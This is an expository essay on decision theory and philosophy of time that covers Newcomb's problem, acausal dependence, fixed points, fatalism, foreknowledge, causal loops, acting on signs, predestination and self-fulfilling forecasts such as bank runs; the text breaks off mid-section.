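# Acausal and retrocausal arguments from fixed points to present choices

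## Dependence without causation, and what a fixed point is

Most advice about choosing assumes that a choice matters through its effects, but some philosophical arguments do not. In an acausal argument, a present choice is connected to some fact it cannot bring about, such as what an accurate predictor wrote down yesterday or what an identical mind is deciding in another galaxy. This connection, called acausal dependence, might exist because the choice and the fact come from the same reasoning. In a retrocausal argument, a later event or agent influences an earlier choice, sometimes literally but more often as a manner of speaking. The simplest case, first published in 1969, comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Later writers have extended the same ideas to bargains between civilisations that can never exchange a signal, and to claims about the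 basis of morality.

Many of these arguments also rely on a fixed point, which is roughly a state that stays the same once everyone has reasoned about it. If each party predicts the others, and predicts their predictions, their reasoning may reach such a state, and the arguer then claims that this state binds them all.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). It involves a being whose predictions of your choices you have every reason to trust. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take it alone, and left it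 empty if she expected you to take both.

| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of 99 percent accuracy. One way to use that figure is to ask what you should expect to find, supposing that you turn out to choose one way or the other:

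- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

This evidential reasoning favors taking one box by a wide margin. The other way of reasoning starts from the fact that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. Let p be the probability that it is full. Nothing you do now can change p, so the expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000 × p, and the expected value of taking both is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both therefore pays $1,000 more whatever p is, and so whether the box is full or empty.

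The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. She needs to be right with a probability above 0.5005, the point at which the two options have equal evidential value. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) point out in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* that she does not have to go first, and that the problem needs only a box whose contents do not depend causally on the choice.

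### Three ways to choose

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. When one-boxers ask why she isn't rich, she answers that the set-up rewards irrational people, and that she got as much as she could from the boxes in front of her. She can also grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* does, that it may be rational to train oneself in advance to be a one-boxer, since the training would influence the prediction, even though one-boxing remains irrational when the time comes to choose.

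Evidential decision theory says to choose the act that would be the best news. In Newcomb's problem, it values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, provided you are not already certain what you will do (you cannot calculate what to expect given an event of probability zero). Critics reply with the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 percent of those who have it a fatal cancer. Declining a cigarette would be good news about your health but would do nothing to improve it. The philosopher David Lewis called choosing on this basis managing the news. Evidential theorists have a partial defence, which requires people to know their own motives rather well. If the lesion works by producing an urge to smoke, the urge is the bad news, and once you have noticed it, smoking gives you no further evidence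 of the lesion.

Policy-level reasoning means choosing the general rule you would want to follow in every situation you might have faced, including those you now know did not happen. Suppose you are dying in a desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99 percent accuracy offers to take you to town if you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, you gain nothing by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares show that causal and evidential reasoners both refuse at that point, so the driver usually detects that their promise is false and leaves them behind. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, and the driver misjudges honest and dishonest passengers equally often, a rule of paying loses $10,990 on average and a rule of refusing loses $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a related approach, functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of her own decision procedure would lead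 to the best result. In the version they prefer, she compares whole policies. Someone who reasons at the policy level would also pay in counterfactual mugging, where a stranger asks for money because of a bet you never agreed to and have already lost.

Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 31 percent of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards taking one box and 39 percent towards taking two. Among specialists in decision theory, 73 percent favoured two. Everyday choices do little to settle the dispute, because the causal and evidential theories nearly always recommend the same act. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb cases favour the causal theory and that other cases, devised by Arif Ahmed, favour the evidential one, so a new account is needed to give the right answer in all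 of them. Bourne and Caddick Bourne doubt that the cases can test the theories, since each side's reasons count as reasons only by its own standard.

### The copy with a whiteboard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on whether one can control the past, offers an example meant to make acausal dependence vivid. You are a deterministic computer program. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, moves it light-years away, and gives both of you exactly the same inputs, including a room with a whiteboard and some markers. Write a sentence on your board and the same sentence appears on the other one. No signal could cross the distance in time, and you cause nothing there. But if someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail however ingeniously you tried, because the copy would be trying the same trick. (Carlsmith goes on to let the twins play a prisoner's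 dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other.)

Carlsmith calls this "control", in a restricted sense. You decide what was on the other board all along, but you do not change it from one thing to another. The same applies across time. If the copying took place on Monday and you write on Friday, then Monday's program and its inputs already determined what you would write, and in writing it you settle what that program was always going to produce. Carlsmith finds this extremely weird, but suggests that it may not be much more puzzling than ordinary choice in a deterministic world, where the future is equally settled and people still make decisions. He is assuming compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though earlier events determine it. A sceptic can accept every fact in the story but reject the word "control", on the grounds that the copying process explains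 why the boards match and your choice is only correlated with what is on the other board.

The twins' choices differ from an ordinary correlation because they result from the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, though neither causes the other's output. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one in Paris would not change the color of the one in Tokyo. A predictor with a good model of you is like the second calculator. The smoking lesion is not, because it computes nothing about your decision, so Yudkowsky and Soares recommend both taking one box and smoking.

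Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out which facts depend on a decision in this way, which is a serious technical gap. If your decision procedure in fact outputs "two boxes", it does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would have followed had it output "one box" means asking what would follow from a contradiction. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, including both "the box would have been full" and "the box would have been empty". People still reason about such things tolerably well in practice, as mathematicians do when they explore a conjecture that may be false.

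Carlsmith himself has reservations. The intuition is strongest when the copies match perfectly, and he expects that even small psychological differences could make them behave differently once they started to experiment. The link between two human voters may be very weak, and it is weaker still for anyone who votes because of exotic decision theory, since hardly anyone else reasons that way. He is confident that causal decision theory is wrong but unsure what should replace it. He thinks evidential reasoning gives wrong answers in some cases, and that policy-level reasoning leaves it unclear which of the things you now know you should disregard when picking a policy. He suspects that any attempt to act on such ideas at the scale of the whole universe, with our present understanding, would look badly misguided in hindsight, and he advises against doing things that look stupid by ordinary standards.

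### Fixed points

In mathematics, a fixed point of a process f is a state x that the process returns unchanged, so that f(x) = x. Suppose a fifth of a club's members will attend a meeting whatever they hear, and that announcing an expected attendance of p draws in a further share of 0.5p. Actual attendance is then

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

If the announced attendance is p, the share of people who come is 0.2 + 0.5p. So 60 percent come if the announcement is 80 percent, and 50 percent come if it is 60 percent. The announcement is correct when p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives 0.5p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, or 40 percent.

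This fixed point is also stable, meaning that the process returns to it after a small disturbance. If the secretary keeps announcing the last attendance as the next forecast, each round halves the distance from 0.4, so 0.8 leads to 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and so on. A fixed point need not be stable. The process g(p) = 2p − 0.4 has the same fixed point, since 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, but each round doubles the distance from it, so 0.41 leads to 0.42, 0.44 and 0.48. A process can also have several fixed points (squaring leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged) or none (adding 1 changes every number).

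Reasoning can be a process of this kind. A person starts with a belief about what he will do, works out what would be best given that belief, revises the belief, and repeats. In the story Death in Damascus, a man can spend the night in Damascus or in Aleppo, and Death, who predicts him well, will be waiting wherever she expects him to go. If he settles on Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death is in Aleppo, so Damascus looks better. If he settles on Damascus, the reverse holds. But if he decides by tossing a fair coin that Death cannot foresee, neither city looks better, and he has no reason to revise his belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates this to Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to all the others. A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of everyone's best responses taken together.

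Newcomb's problem also has a fixed point, which depends on how the person reasons. A causal reasoner who plans to take both boxes reflects on that plan, still finds that taking both pays $1,000 more than taking one, and keeps the plan. A typical evidential reasoner settles on taking one box. So a fixed point belongs to a particular reasoning process, and it need not be a good outcome. The causal reasoner's fixed point is stable but usually pays only $1,000.

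### Logical truths, settled events and equilibria

The word "fixed" has at least two other uses in these arguments.

A logically necessary truth is fixed in the sense that it could not have been otherwise. That 6288 + 1048 is 7336 is such a truth, and so is the output of a given program on a given input. A settled future event is fixed in the sense that it is going to happen, and that whoever knows this can rely on it. Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss a case from the philosopher Nikk Effingham in which a man's future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and reports a nuclear war. If time cannot be changed, his arrival and his report are now part of history. (The war may not be. Effingham's grim suggestion is that someone could deceive the man into believing in a war, poison him and send him back, and the story would still be consistent.)

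An equilibrium of reasoning is fixed in the mathematical sense because a process returns the state it started from. A sum or a future war has no such process. One could invent a function that returns 7336 for every input, and 7336 would be its fixed point, but the function would not explain why the sum is 7336. A closed loop in time is a more interesting case because its events have to reproduce themselves all the way round, a requirement one can write as f(x) = x. The loop produces that fixed point, and an event that merely lies in the future has no such loop.

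Arguments often shift from one sense to another, and the shift can be hard to notice because one of the steps is sound. The function 0.2 + 0.5p necessarily has its fixed point at 0.4, but it does not follow that 40 percent of any actual club must attend, because logic does not require the members to respond to announcements in that way. Likewise, it may be a theorem that agents who reason in manner f all arrive at agreement A. Someone who concludes that A is inevitable has also assumed, without saying so, that the agents do reason in manner f, that f has no other fixed point, and that they start near enough to A to reach it.

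Mistaking a settled event for an equilibrium has more practical consequences. If attendance is at a stable equilibrium and something pushes it up a little, it drifts back. A settled event may be going to happen only because of what particular people are about to do, and if one of them were to act differently, something else would happen. Anyone who hears that an outcome is "fixed" and concludes that opposing it is pointless has assumed that it would withstand interference as a stable equilibrium does, when "fixed" meant only that it will occur.

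### Two senses of "ought"

The ambiguity of "ought" matters just as much. Given his goal, a poisoner who wants his victim dead ought to use the larger dose, even if he morally ought not to poison anyone. Decision theory uses "ought" in the first sense. The blog essay *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* explains that decision theorists ask which acts a person should choose given her preferences, and leave it to other areas of philosophy whether the preferences or the acts are right or wrong.

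Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the desert rescue has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and full. Yet some philosophers feel that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. One explanation Yudkowsky and Soares consider is that the rescue has moral overtones, since a passenger who refuses to pay is betraying someone who saved his life. Carlsmith suggests removing these overtones by replacing the driver with a mean, unconscious machine that demands that you burn the money in the street and destroys itself before you get to the cash machine. Any remaining reason to burn the money has nothing to do with gratitude or anyone's welfare.

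We need to take the same care with equilibria. Suppose every shopkeeper on a street pays a gang, because the gang ruins anyone who refuses and no shopkeeper can resist alone. Given what each shopkeeper wants and what the others are doing, each ought to pay, and the arrangement may last for decades. But that doesn't give the gang a right to the money.

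## Choosing when the outcome is already settled

If something is going to happen anyway, it can seem pointless to do anything about it. People have argued for this conclusion from fate, from truths about the future, from prophecy and from the laws of physics. In each case, a present choice is tied to a fact that the chooser cannot cause, so these arguments can also be used to test causal and evidential decision theory.

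### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers discussed what they called the idle argument, in which a sick person wonders whether to call a doctor:

1. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to.
2. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
4. So calling a doctor is pointless.

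Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, believed in fate and so accepted the first premise, but he rejected the next two. He argued that your recovery may be fated only together with the doctor's visit. Cicero reports this reply in *On Fate* with the example of the wrestler Milo. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it does not follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent.

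The argument goes wrong at the phrase "whether or not". The premise that you will recover is about what will happen, and it doesn't support the further claim that you would recover even if you didn't call a doctor. Berkovski makes the same point in *Logical fatalism and causal nihilism* with the example of Jones, who is fated to shoot himself tomorrow and die, but who will still die because he loaded the gun and fired it.

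### Logical fatalism

Logical fatalism does without the faulty phrase. It relies on statements about the future being true in advance. In Berkovski's version it is six o'clock, and Jones is about to eat:

1. Jones has no choice now about the fact that, at five o'clock, it was true that he eats at 6:01.
2. Necessarily, if that was true at five o'clock, Jones eats at 6:01.
3. So Jones has no choice about eating at 6:01.

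The first premise relies on our inability to do anything about the past. The second relies on a statement with a date and time not switching between true and false. The argument also needs the rule of inference that if you have no choice about one thing, and it necessitates another, you have no choice about the second. The conclusion is stronger than the idle argument's, since it implies that Jones never had a choice to deliberate about.

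Critics usually reject the first premise. Jones can do nothing about what he had for breakfast, but "Jones eats at 6:01" was true at five o'clock only because of what he does at 6:01. The philosopher Trenton Merricks has argued in this way that truth depends on what happens and not the reverse. If so, anyone who insists that Jones has no choice about the earlier truth is assuming that he has no choice about eating, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Aristotle, in his discussion of whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, is usually read as giving a different reply, that such statements about the future are not yet true or false.

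Berkovski objects that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary causes. Suppose Jones eats because he finds a cake at six o'clock. The cake cannot affect what was true at five, and what was true at five necessitates the eating, so by a parallel rule the cake has no effect on the eating. The same argument applies to any event, so no event would cause another. A fatalist might answer that the cake is a cause in a weaker sense, perhaps because energy flows from it to Jones. But in that sense Jones's decision to eat also causes his eating, so fatalism gives him no reason to stop making decisions.

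### News from the future

Without foreknowledge, nobody could have looked up at five o'clock what was true about 6:01. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of a future event that the event itself causes, as yesterday's rain causes your memory of it. He imagines an oracle who perceives the future, perhaps as a time traveller or with a crystal ball.

The philosopher Huw Price argued in 2012 that reliable news of this kind poses a problem for causal decision theory. Normally your confidence that a fair coin will land heads should match the chance, 50 percent. But if a trustworthy oracle tells you it will land tails, you should expect tails, even though the coin is fair. David Lewis, a leading causal theorist, allowed for this by letting people set chances aside when they have such evidence. Price saw a tension between this exception and Lewis's decision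 theory, because if news from the future can outweigh what you know about chances, it is unclear why it should never outweigh what you know about causes, for instance when the news links one of your options to a prize.

Price concludes that causal dependence is itself sensitive to what we have reason to believe will happen, a view he calls EviCausalism. According to Bourne and Caddick Bourne, Nikk Effingham makes the narrower claim that causal decision theory survives but leads to the same choices as its rival in time-travel cases. Bourne and Caddick Bourne find neither argument compelling, and reply that missing out on a prize after reasoning well by her own standard may make someone look absurd but doesn't make her irrational.

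Gallow replies that foreknowledge raises no new problem for causal decision theory. Suppose the oracle has announced that a fair coin will land tails, and a causal theorist is offered a bet that costs $50 and pays $150 on heads. If she relies on the chances, she values the bet at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and so accepts a bet she knows she will lose. Gallow agrees that this is terrible advice, but blames the use of chances. How the coin lands does not depend on whether she bets, so she should hold tails fixed when working out what betting would achieve, which makes the bet worth −$50.

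In another of Gallow's cases, Santa has put a toy in one gift and coal in the other. One gift is for you and the other is for your sister. You have a purely decorative sticker, and the oracle says that the gift you put it on contains the toy. An evidential theorist would pay to put the sticker on her own gift. Gallow asks us to imagine an onlooker who can see inside both gifts. If he watched you pay $90 to put the sticker on yours, he would think you were wasting your money, since the sticker does not move the toy. The evidential theorist can reply that everyone who pays gets the toy. This is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem, with an oracle in place of the predictor, and it's hard to see why anyone who took two boxes there should change her mind here.

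Gallow also distinguishes what is known from what is inevitable. Suppose you can have either $1 or $100, and the oracle says you will take the $1. You should still take the $100. If the oracle is right, you won't, and you will have chosen badly, like someone who knows he will oversleep and miss an important meeting. Knowing this doesn't excuse him, because if he got up, his supposed knowledge would turn out to be false.

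### The pauper's armour

One of Gallow's examples shows how far apart the two theories can be. A prince is sending you, a pauper, into battle tomorrow. You could spend your life's savings on armour. The chance of surviving is 90 percent with armour and 10 percent without it, and you value your life ten times as much as your savings:

| | You survive | You die |
|---|---|---|
| You buy armour | 10 | 0 |
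| You keep your savings | 11 | 1 |

Before any prophecy, buying armour is the better choice under both theories. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, compared with 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 for going without.

Now the oracle tells you that you will survive. If you are an evidential theorist and trust her completely, you consider only the first column. Buying is worth 10 and not buying is worth 11, so you should keep your money.

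The causal calculation is harder because it depends on what each option would cause, which in turn depends on which kind of survivor you are. Let p be your confidence that you will buy.

- If you are going to buy, buying gets you 10. Going without would have exposed you to the ordinary risks, and would have been worth 2.
- If you are not going to buy, going without gets you 11. Buying would have been worth 9, since armour carries a 10 percent risk of death and the prophecy covers only what you actually do.

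Buying is therefore worth 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p, and not buying is worth 2p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 9p. The two are equal when p = 0.2. If you are more than 20 percent confident that you will buy, buying is the better choice, and its advantage grows as you become more confident. Below 20 percent, not buying is better, increasingly so as p falls. So deliberation has stable fixed points at p = 1 and p = 0, and an unstable one at p = 0.2.

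Gallow considers it a defect that the advice depends on what you expect to do. But the defect also appears without an oracle, for example if a fairy godmother has left you a cake in whichever of two cities she predicted you would visit. He defends the value the theory assigns to the armour. If a friend bought it and survived, you would think it had very probably saved her life, and you would be wrong to tell her she was going to survive no matter what.

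The prophecy is also evidence about who buys. Suppose half of all paupers buy armour whatever the oracle tells them. Out of 100 buyers 90 survive, and out of 100 non-buyers 10 do, so 90 percent of the people who hear good news are buyers. For a pauper who starts from that figure, p = 0.9, so buying is worth 9.9 and not buying is worth 2.9. As the evidential theorist points out, non-buyers who hear good news end up with 11 instead of 10, but only one non-buyer in ten hears good news.

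### Bilking and causal loops

The bilking argument challenges the idea that causes can come after their effects. Suppose someone claims that a later event L causes an earlier event E. We could wait to find out whether E has happened, then try to prevent L if it has and bring L about if it hasn't. If we succeed, L and E do not go together, so L was not the cause. If we never succeed, something must be stopping us, and that needs explaining.

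Michael Dummett examined this argument in *Bringing about the Past* (1964) with a story about a tribal chief. The young men of the tribe travel for two days to a lion hunt, hunt for two days and spend two days coming home. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, though the hunt is over after the fourth. A sceptic might tell him that the last two days of dancing are wasted, because either the men have been brave or they haven't. Dummett observes that this is the idle argument applied to the past, and that it is no better than the original.

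A test would be a more serious challenge to the chief's belief that dancing works. Messengers could bring news of the hunt early, and the chief could agree to dance after hearing that the men were cowards. If he dances and the report was true, that counts against his belief. But the reports might keep turning out to be false whenever he dances. Or he might find, after bad news, that his legs will not move, in which case he cannot simply decide to dance. Dummett concludes that the chief cannot believe both that it is up to him whether he dances and that he can find out how the men behaved independently of whether he intends to dance. We take the second belief for granted about nearly everything in the past, which is why trying to affect the past makes no sense to us. Someone who lacked that belief could coherently dance to make the men have been brave.

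*Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument* (Ismael 2003) removes people from the story by using a machine devised by the philosopher John Earman. A rocket fires a probe into the past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if and only if a sensor detects the probe arriving. If the rocket fires, the probe arrives and the switch comes on, so the rocket does not fire. If it does not fire, no probe arrives and the switch stays off, so the rocket fires. If the machine works perfectly, the process has no fixed point, because each outcome leads to the other.

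Ismael points out that each outcome leads to the other only if every part works, so the story avoids contradiction only if something always fails. She imagines technicians launching 70 such rockets every minute, 16 hours a day, for 17 years. Each of these attempts, about 417 million in all, would go wrong, perhaps because of a wiring fault in one case and a stray probe in the next.

Price and the philosopher Paul Horwich thought that such a run of failures would be a wild coincidence, and that this makes time travel improbable. Ismael illustrates the coincidence by adding a button that overrides the safety switch. A well-built rocket usually works when the button is down, because the loop is broken, but every attempt goes wrong when it is up, even though the button doesn't cause the faults. She argues that this is still not mysterious. If the loop is closed and a rocket leaves the pad, a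 fault must occur later, because otherwise the safety switch would have stopped the launch. We make the same kind of inference whenever we conclude from an event that its necessary conditions were met. The only difference here is that one of those conditions comes after the event.

Ismael's analysis answers the charge that loops would involve inexplicable correlations. It gives us less reason to expect any loops, since the consistent histories all depend on faults that good machines rarely have. She admits that it is not fully satisfying in the human case. A time traveller standing over his infant self with a gun can shoot in the sense that nothing up to that moment rules it out, yet we know he won't succeed. People tend to feel that being free to shoot involves more than that. She thinks this discomfort is about freedom in any world with a settled future, rather than loops in particular.

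### Betting on the laws of nature

If the laws of nature are deterministic, then the distant past and the laws together settle what you are about to do, and a choice can be tied to a settled fact without any oracle or time machine. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a woman called Suzie who believes that she is free and that earlier events determine everything she does. She must choose between two bets on P, the claim that yesterday's state of the world was such as to make her take Bet 2:

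| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

She cannot influence what happened yesterday, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false, so causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turned this sort of case into a dilemma. A causal theorist would like to accept two claims. The first is that if you are confident that some deterministic theory is true, and care only about speaking the truth, you must answer "yes" when someone asks whether it is true. The second is that you must take both boxes in a problem like Newcomb's. Elga proves that, given some modest assumptions, a causal theorist can't accept both.

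*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) restates the proof using a raised hand. Let D be the theory, and let H be the claim that the distant past was of a kind that, together with D, implies that you raise your hand now. There are two problems.

- In the first, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false.
- In the second, you get a large sum if H is true, whatever you do, and a small extra sum for keeping your hand down. Let these be $1,000,000 and $1,000.

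The causal theorist wants to raise her hand in the first problem, because she believes D, and to keep it down in the second, because the past is already settled and the extra money is free. But if D is true, she raises her hand exactly when H is true, so she has to decide what to hold fixed when she compares the two acts.

Suppose she holds the laws fixed and is 90 percent confident that D is true, whichever act she considers. If she raises her hand, H is true whenever D is, so she expects at least $900,000 in the second problem. If she keeps her hand down, H can be true only if D is false, so she expects at most 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. She therefore raises her hand, which amounts to taking one box.

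Suppose instead that she holds the past fixed, so H has the same probability h whichever act she considers. In the first problem, if she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true, so her probability of winning is at most h. If she keeps it down, D is false whenever H is true, so her probability of winning is at least h. Betting on D is therefore never the better choice, however confident she is that D is true.

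Since the agent controls neither the past nor the laws, the obvious remedy is to hold both fixed. *Decision-making under determinism* sets out the appeal of doing so, but the past and the laws together leave only one act possible, so she has no options to compare. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, traces the trouble to the standard theory of counterfactuals. On that theory, if the present of a deterministic world were different in any way, either the laws would have been violated or the distant past would have been different.

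Fusco replies that Elga's proof assumes the same probabilities in both problems, and that a deliberating person's probabilities change once she learns what the prizes are. Her simplest example involves a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. If she starts out 75 percent sure that he expected her to stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. The more she inclines to stay, the surer she becomes that the money is at home. A different predictor might have paid $20 into her bank account if he expected her to stay, and left $5 for her in Secaucus in any case. Then going is always worth $5 more, and as she boards the bus she becomes sure that he saw it coming. She has started from the same probabilities, acted differently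 in the two cases and reasoned consistently in both. (Fusco's own version of the theory would also allow her to go to Secaucus in the first case, since once on the bus she would expect the $15 to be there.)

If someone insists that the woman with the raised hand faces both of Elga's problems at once, Fusco adds the payoffs. Keeping the hand down is then better in every case only if the extra $1,000 is bigger than the prize for being right about D. Otherwise, causal decision theory does not make a fixed recommendation.

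This shows that one set of initial probabilities can lead to different acts, but it doesn't seem to be enough. If the past is held fixed in both problems, betting on D is never better, whatever value h has when she acts. A causal theorist who wants to bet on D therefore has to explain why the laws should stay fixed in one problem and the past in the other. Fusco thinks that practical advice can be given without settling whether the past or the laws would have been different. According to Fusco, James Joyce, another defender of causal decision theory, goes further. He holds that if D is true, one of the two acts is impossible, so there is no real decision to make, and that the agent should consider only the cases in which D is false.

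### Acting for the sake of a sign

Most people have never heard of these theories, but they sometimes face choices that indicate a fact without affecting it. In *The practical arrow*, Price imagines an angel watching a woman in Berlin choose a doughnut. The angel may take her choice of one kind as a sign that she grew up in the city, and he might hope that she picks it. But it would be odd for her to pick it in order to have had a Berlin childhood. Price follows the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held that, for us as we deliberate, our possible present choices are irrelevant to anything in the past, even though other people can treat them as signs of it.

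The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky found that people do not always deliberate in this way. In *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984), they asked 38 students to keep an arm in very cold water as long as they could bear. The students then pedalled an exercise bicycle and heard that people have one of two types of heart, one associated with a long life and the other with a short life and heart disease. Some heard that exercise makes people with the good type more tolerant of cold water, and the others that it makes them less tolerant. When the students put an arm in the water again, the first group tended to keep it there longer than before and the second group took it out sooner, even though putting up with cold water cannot change a person's type of heart.

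Only nine of the 38 admitted trying to change their time. Most of the others concluded that they had the good type of heart, while most of the nine did not. This makes sense, because a result you produce on purpose is poor evidence about your heart. It would be wrong to describe these students as convinced evidential decision theorists, since the result reassured them mainly when they did not notice that they were producing it.

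The second experiment asked 315 participants to imagine that they supported Party A in a country where each of two parties had four million supporters and another two million voters were unaligned. The winner was expected to lead by 200,000 to 400,000 votes, so a single vote would make no difference. Some participants read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers, and others that it would depend on the unaligned voters. The first group was more willing to vote. Their own turnout could be a sign that other Party A supporters were voting too, although their votes would affect the result no more than the other group's. This experiment measured what people said they would do in an imaginary election, so it is weaker evidence about behaviour than the cold-water experiment.

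Later work repeated the first finding with a different task and narrowed it. In *Self-deception Requires Vagueness* (2010), Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and York Hagmayer had people track dots on a screen as fast as they could, after telling them that speed indicated either above- or below-average intelligence. Participants shifted their speed in the flattering direction when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave precise values.

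### Predestination

Calvinists, the Protestant followers of the sixteenth-century reformer John Calvin, faced a choice of this kind with much more at stake. They believed that God had decided who would be saved before creating the world. The Westminster Confession, which English and Scottish theologians drew up in the 1640s, says that the number of the saved cannot change. It also denies that God chose them because he foresaw their faith or good works. Yet it calls good works the fruits and evidences of a true faith, so a hard-working and sober life was a sign of salvation but could not earn it.

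A believer who cared only about his own salvation and preferred idleness might have reasoned that he could be idle because the decree was already made. The Confession's reply is close to the one Chrysippus gave. God has ordained the means as well as the end, so the elect come to salvation through faith and a holy life, and it would be a mistake to expect salvation without them.

Max Weber argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05) that the doctrine led Calvinists to work without rest rather than fall idle, because they were desperate to know whether they were saved and success in a calling reassured them. If he was right, they were acting for the sake of a sign. Their situation was closer to the smoking lesion than to Newcomb's problem, because God's decree was supposed to produce their good works, as the lesion produces the love of smoking, rather than predict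 them. A man who worked hard purely to reassure himself therefore had the same difficulty as the students who knew they were keeping an arm in the water on purpose. Calvin had warned believers against looking for certainty in their own works and told them to look to Christ.

Weber relied heavily on what ministers advised, which is weak evidence of why their congregants worked. Davide Cantoni's *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation* (2015) compared the growth of 272 cities in the German lands between 1300 and 1900 and found that the Protestant ones grew no faster. But many of those cities were Lutheran, and Lutherans put much less weight on predestination than Calvinists did. The result therefore counts more against a general link between Protestantism and prosperity than against Weber's account of what anxious Calvinists did.

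## Predictions that help to make themselves true

Some facts can be changed, through ordinary causes, by what people believe about them, whereas a Calvinist's hard work could not alter God's decree. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is about to fail and all ask for their money at once. The example involves no predictor or time machine, so it can help show how much a fixed point determines by itself.

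Let p be the probability people assign to an event, and let f(p) be its true probability once they believe p. Their belief is correct if p = f(p), that is, if p is a fixed point of f.

### A bank run

Suppose a bank has three large depositors and can repay one of them at short notice, but not two. A newspaper publishes the probability p that the bank will fail, and each depositor independently withdraws with probability p. All three withdraw with probability p³, and exactly two withdraw with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the bank fails with probability

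f(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p).

The forecast is correct if p = p²(3 − 2p). Either p = 0, or we can divide by p and rearrange to get (2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0. So the correct forecasts are 0, 1/2 and 1.

Now suppose that the editor has a draft forecast, works out the probability that would result from publishing it, puts that number in the draft instead, and repeats. Two drafts that start close together end up far apart:

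| Revision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Starting from 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 | 0.998 |

The fixed points at 0 and 1 are stable, and the one at 1/2 is unstable. Near a fixed point, each revision multiplies a small error by roughly the slope of f, which is 6p(1 − p). The slope is 0 at both 0 and 1, so small errors there nearly vanish, but it is 1.5 at 1/2, where they grow by about half with each revision.

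A stable fixed point can lie strictly between 0 and 100 percent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a bank-run function with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent, and again the outer two are stable. In both examples the bank's finances are the same at every fixed point, and only the forecast differs.

### When a correct public forecast exists

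In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that a public forecast can influence the outcome and still be right if the outcome responds to it continuously, without jumps (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

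We can see why on a square graph with the forecast along the bottom, the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve for f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts over any finite number of outcomes.

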